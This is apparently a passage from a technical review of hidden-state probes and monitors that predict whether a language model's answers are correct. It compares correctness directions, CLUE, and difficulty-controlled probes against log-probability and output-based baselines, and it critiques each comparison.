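Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a much more favourable comparison. Their method needs only fifty questions with known answers. For each question $Q_i$, it scales the hidden states to the same length and subtracts the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the correct answer $A_i^+$:

$$d_i = h(Q_i, A_i^+) - \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i} h(Q_i, w)$$

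where $W_i$ is the set of wrong answers. The subtraction cancels whatever all answers to the question have in common. The average of the $d_i$ gives a direction, and the score of a new answer is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

On science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693 with a small Qwen model, against 0.578 for the log-probability of the answer. This is weaker evidence for hidden states than it seems, because log-probability is a single number that also depends on how common the wording is, whereas Li and colleagues' output monitor combined many signals. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two scores but did not combine them, so the result doesn't show how much the direction adds to log-probability. They also scored every answer option, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the AUROC measures how well the direction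 separates true answers from false ones, not how well it finds the model's own mistakes.

The direction was also better than log-probability at choosing among the answer options. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was 10 to 32 percentage points higher across five models. The largest advantage was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where a direction learned from the same kind of question was right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for log-probability.

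A model trained on many copies of a popular myth may give it a high probability, which would explain why log-probability did so badly on TruthfulQA. But the result does not prove that the model's hidden states represent whether an answer is true. Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating careful answers from overconfident ones. Part of that difference may be in the wording, so a monitor that reads only the text could also detect it.

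### Probes on a new kind of question

A probe often works less well on questions unlike those it learned from. In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, a direction learned on ARC-Challenge helped the small Qwen model choose answers to biology questions 20 points more accurately than log-probability did. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural ending for a passage, the same direction was 11 points worse than log-probability, and with a small Llama model it was 27 points worse. The direction also did not help choose among freely written answers to trivia questions, where accuracy was 35.3% with it and 36.0% without it. The researchers attribute this failure to the format, because the direction came from short answers and the model wrote longer ones.

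They attribute the pattern to the angles between directions. Directions learned from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in most of the models, which suggests that the models have no single direction for correctness. But the angles do not fully predict which directions transfer. In the small Qwen model, the science direction worked well on biology even though the two directions were nearly at right angles.

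Orgad and colleagues likewise found that their probes generalized only between tasks that require similar skills. Li and colleagues note that, on new data sets, those probes had only a limited advantage over a baseline that used the model's logits. A probe can therefore do very well on one benchmark but be of little use when users ask a different mix of questions.

### CLUE: comparing reasoning at every layer

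Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which gives a monitor many hidden states to choose from. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use the change from the start of the reasoning to the end, at every layer:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

From 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, they compute the average change for each group. A new solution gets the label of the closer average, with the distance to each average $V$ taken over all $L$ layers:

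$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta h^{(\ell)} - V^{(\ell)} \rVert_2$$

They tested CLUE on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, using 64 solutions to each problem. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-4o, which judged the final part of each solution. The first column of results shows the accuracy a monitor would get by giving every solution the more common label, calculated from each model's average accuracy.

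| Model and year | Always the more common label | GPT-4o | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 55% | 58.6% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 65% | 59.2% | 85.2% |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 79% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 75% | 73.0% | 77.7% |

CLUE was clearly informative for Nemotron. For Polaris, its accuracy was only two or three points above a constant guess, although it recognised 51% of the wrong solutions in 2024 and 70% in 2025. On questions from fields such as law and physics, it classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly, below the 68% that always giving the more common label would have achieved.

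A more demanding test is to choose among solutions to the same problem. On the 2024 problems, the Nemotron solution that CLUE ranked first was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a random solution and 56.7% for a majority vote among all 64. A reranking method based on the model's confidence also scored 56.7%. This suggests that the hidden states contained information that the model's confidence did not, but the ten-point difference is three problems out of 30. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the Polaris solution that CLUE ranked first was right slightly less often than a random one (52.5% against 55.2%).

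Liang and colleagues found that the averages for correct and wrong solutions moved further apart in deeper layers, usually reaching the largest distance near the end of the network. Plots of individual solutions also showed clearer clusters there. The distance alone is weak evidence, because hidden states in both groups can spread out with depth. Armstrong and colleagues got their best results in earlier layers, between 56% and 70% of the way through the network. The best layer may depend on the task, since the first study measured the change over a long chain of reasoning and the second measured the state at the end of a short answer.

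The training method may also matter. Hidden states from two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, were better for reranking than those from two models trained to imitate worked solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because models trained by imitation see no examples of failure. But the four models also differed in other ways, and one of the reported improvements, from 76.7% to 80.0%, reflects only one more problem answered correctly.

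*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all help predict whether the final answer is right. A probe may also score well by detecting any of these in the hidden states.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting only how difficult a question is. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that separates hard questions from easy ones, but uses no information about the individual answers, would have an AUROC of 0.74. Its scores could still help decide which answers to pass to a person. But difficulty may be predictable from the question alone, which would make the hidden states unnecessary. Such a probe also can't distinguish a right answer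 from a wrong one to the same question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this explanation on a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The model solved logic puzzles by reasoning step by step. A probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. The test included only responses that had not stated an answer by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens.

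Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the output monitor six facts about each one, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The last column of the table shows how often each monitor ranked a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question.

| Monitor | AUROC across questions | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 | 52% |
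| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the simple facts predicted errors as well as the hidden states did. Combining the two added 0.053, with an interval that just included zero. This baseline was stricter than a practical one because it included which option was correct, which wouldn't be available to a monitor in use. The comparison shows that difficulty is a serious rival explanation for the probe's signal, but it doesn't measure how much of the signal is difficulty, and Kirin makes no claim about that.

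Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the comparison within questions pairs a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. This comparison covers only 73 pairs, but a larger set of 237 pairs gave a similar result, with the correct answer ranked higher 71% of the time. The signal seems to reflect haste. In 78% of those pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the response than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others.

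A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. The text the model had already written, like its hidden states, revealed errors that token probabilities missed. Once several complete responses were available, adding the early probe to a monitor that used their agreement gave no measurable improvement.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also compared hidden states with information from the prompt, including a category that closely tracked difficulty. Hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting correctness by three percentage points at most, which was within the random variation between test splits. Among questions on obscure subjects, they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

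A model may be unable to correct a likely error even when a probe can detect it. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a probe that predicted fairly well whether a mathematics solution would end in the right answer. When the predicted chance of a right answer was low, they had the model ask a question about its own reasoning and rewrite the doubtful step. Rewriting broke correct solutions as often as it fixed wrong ones.

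### Errors that resemble knowledge

Some wrong answers may leave no sign in the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. The paper distinguishes two kinds of false answer. Detectors reliably find the kind whose hidden states form their own cluster, but standard detectors fail on the kind whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers.

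Suppose a model has often seen Sydney and Australia mentioned together and answers that Sydney is the capital. It may recall this association much as it recalls that Paris is the capital of France. A probe that has learned to recognise recall would then accept both answers, just as a distance monitor accepts a chicken that the network labels "duck" when the network has learned to detect water.
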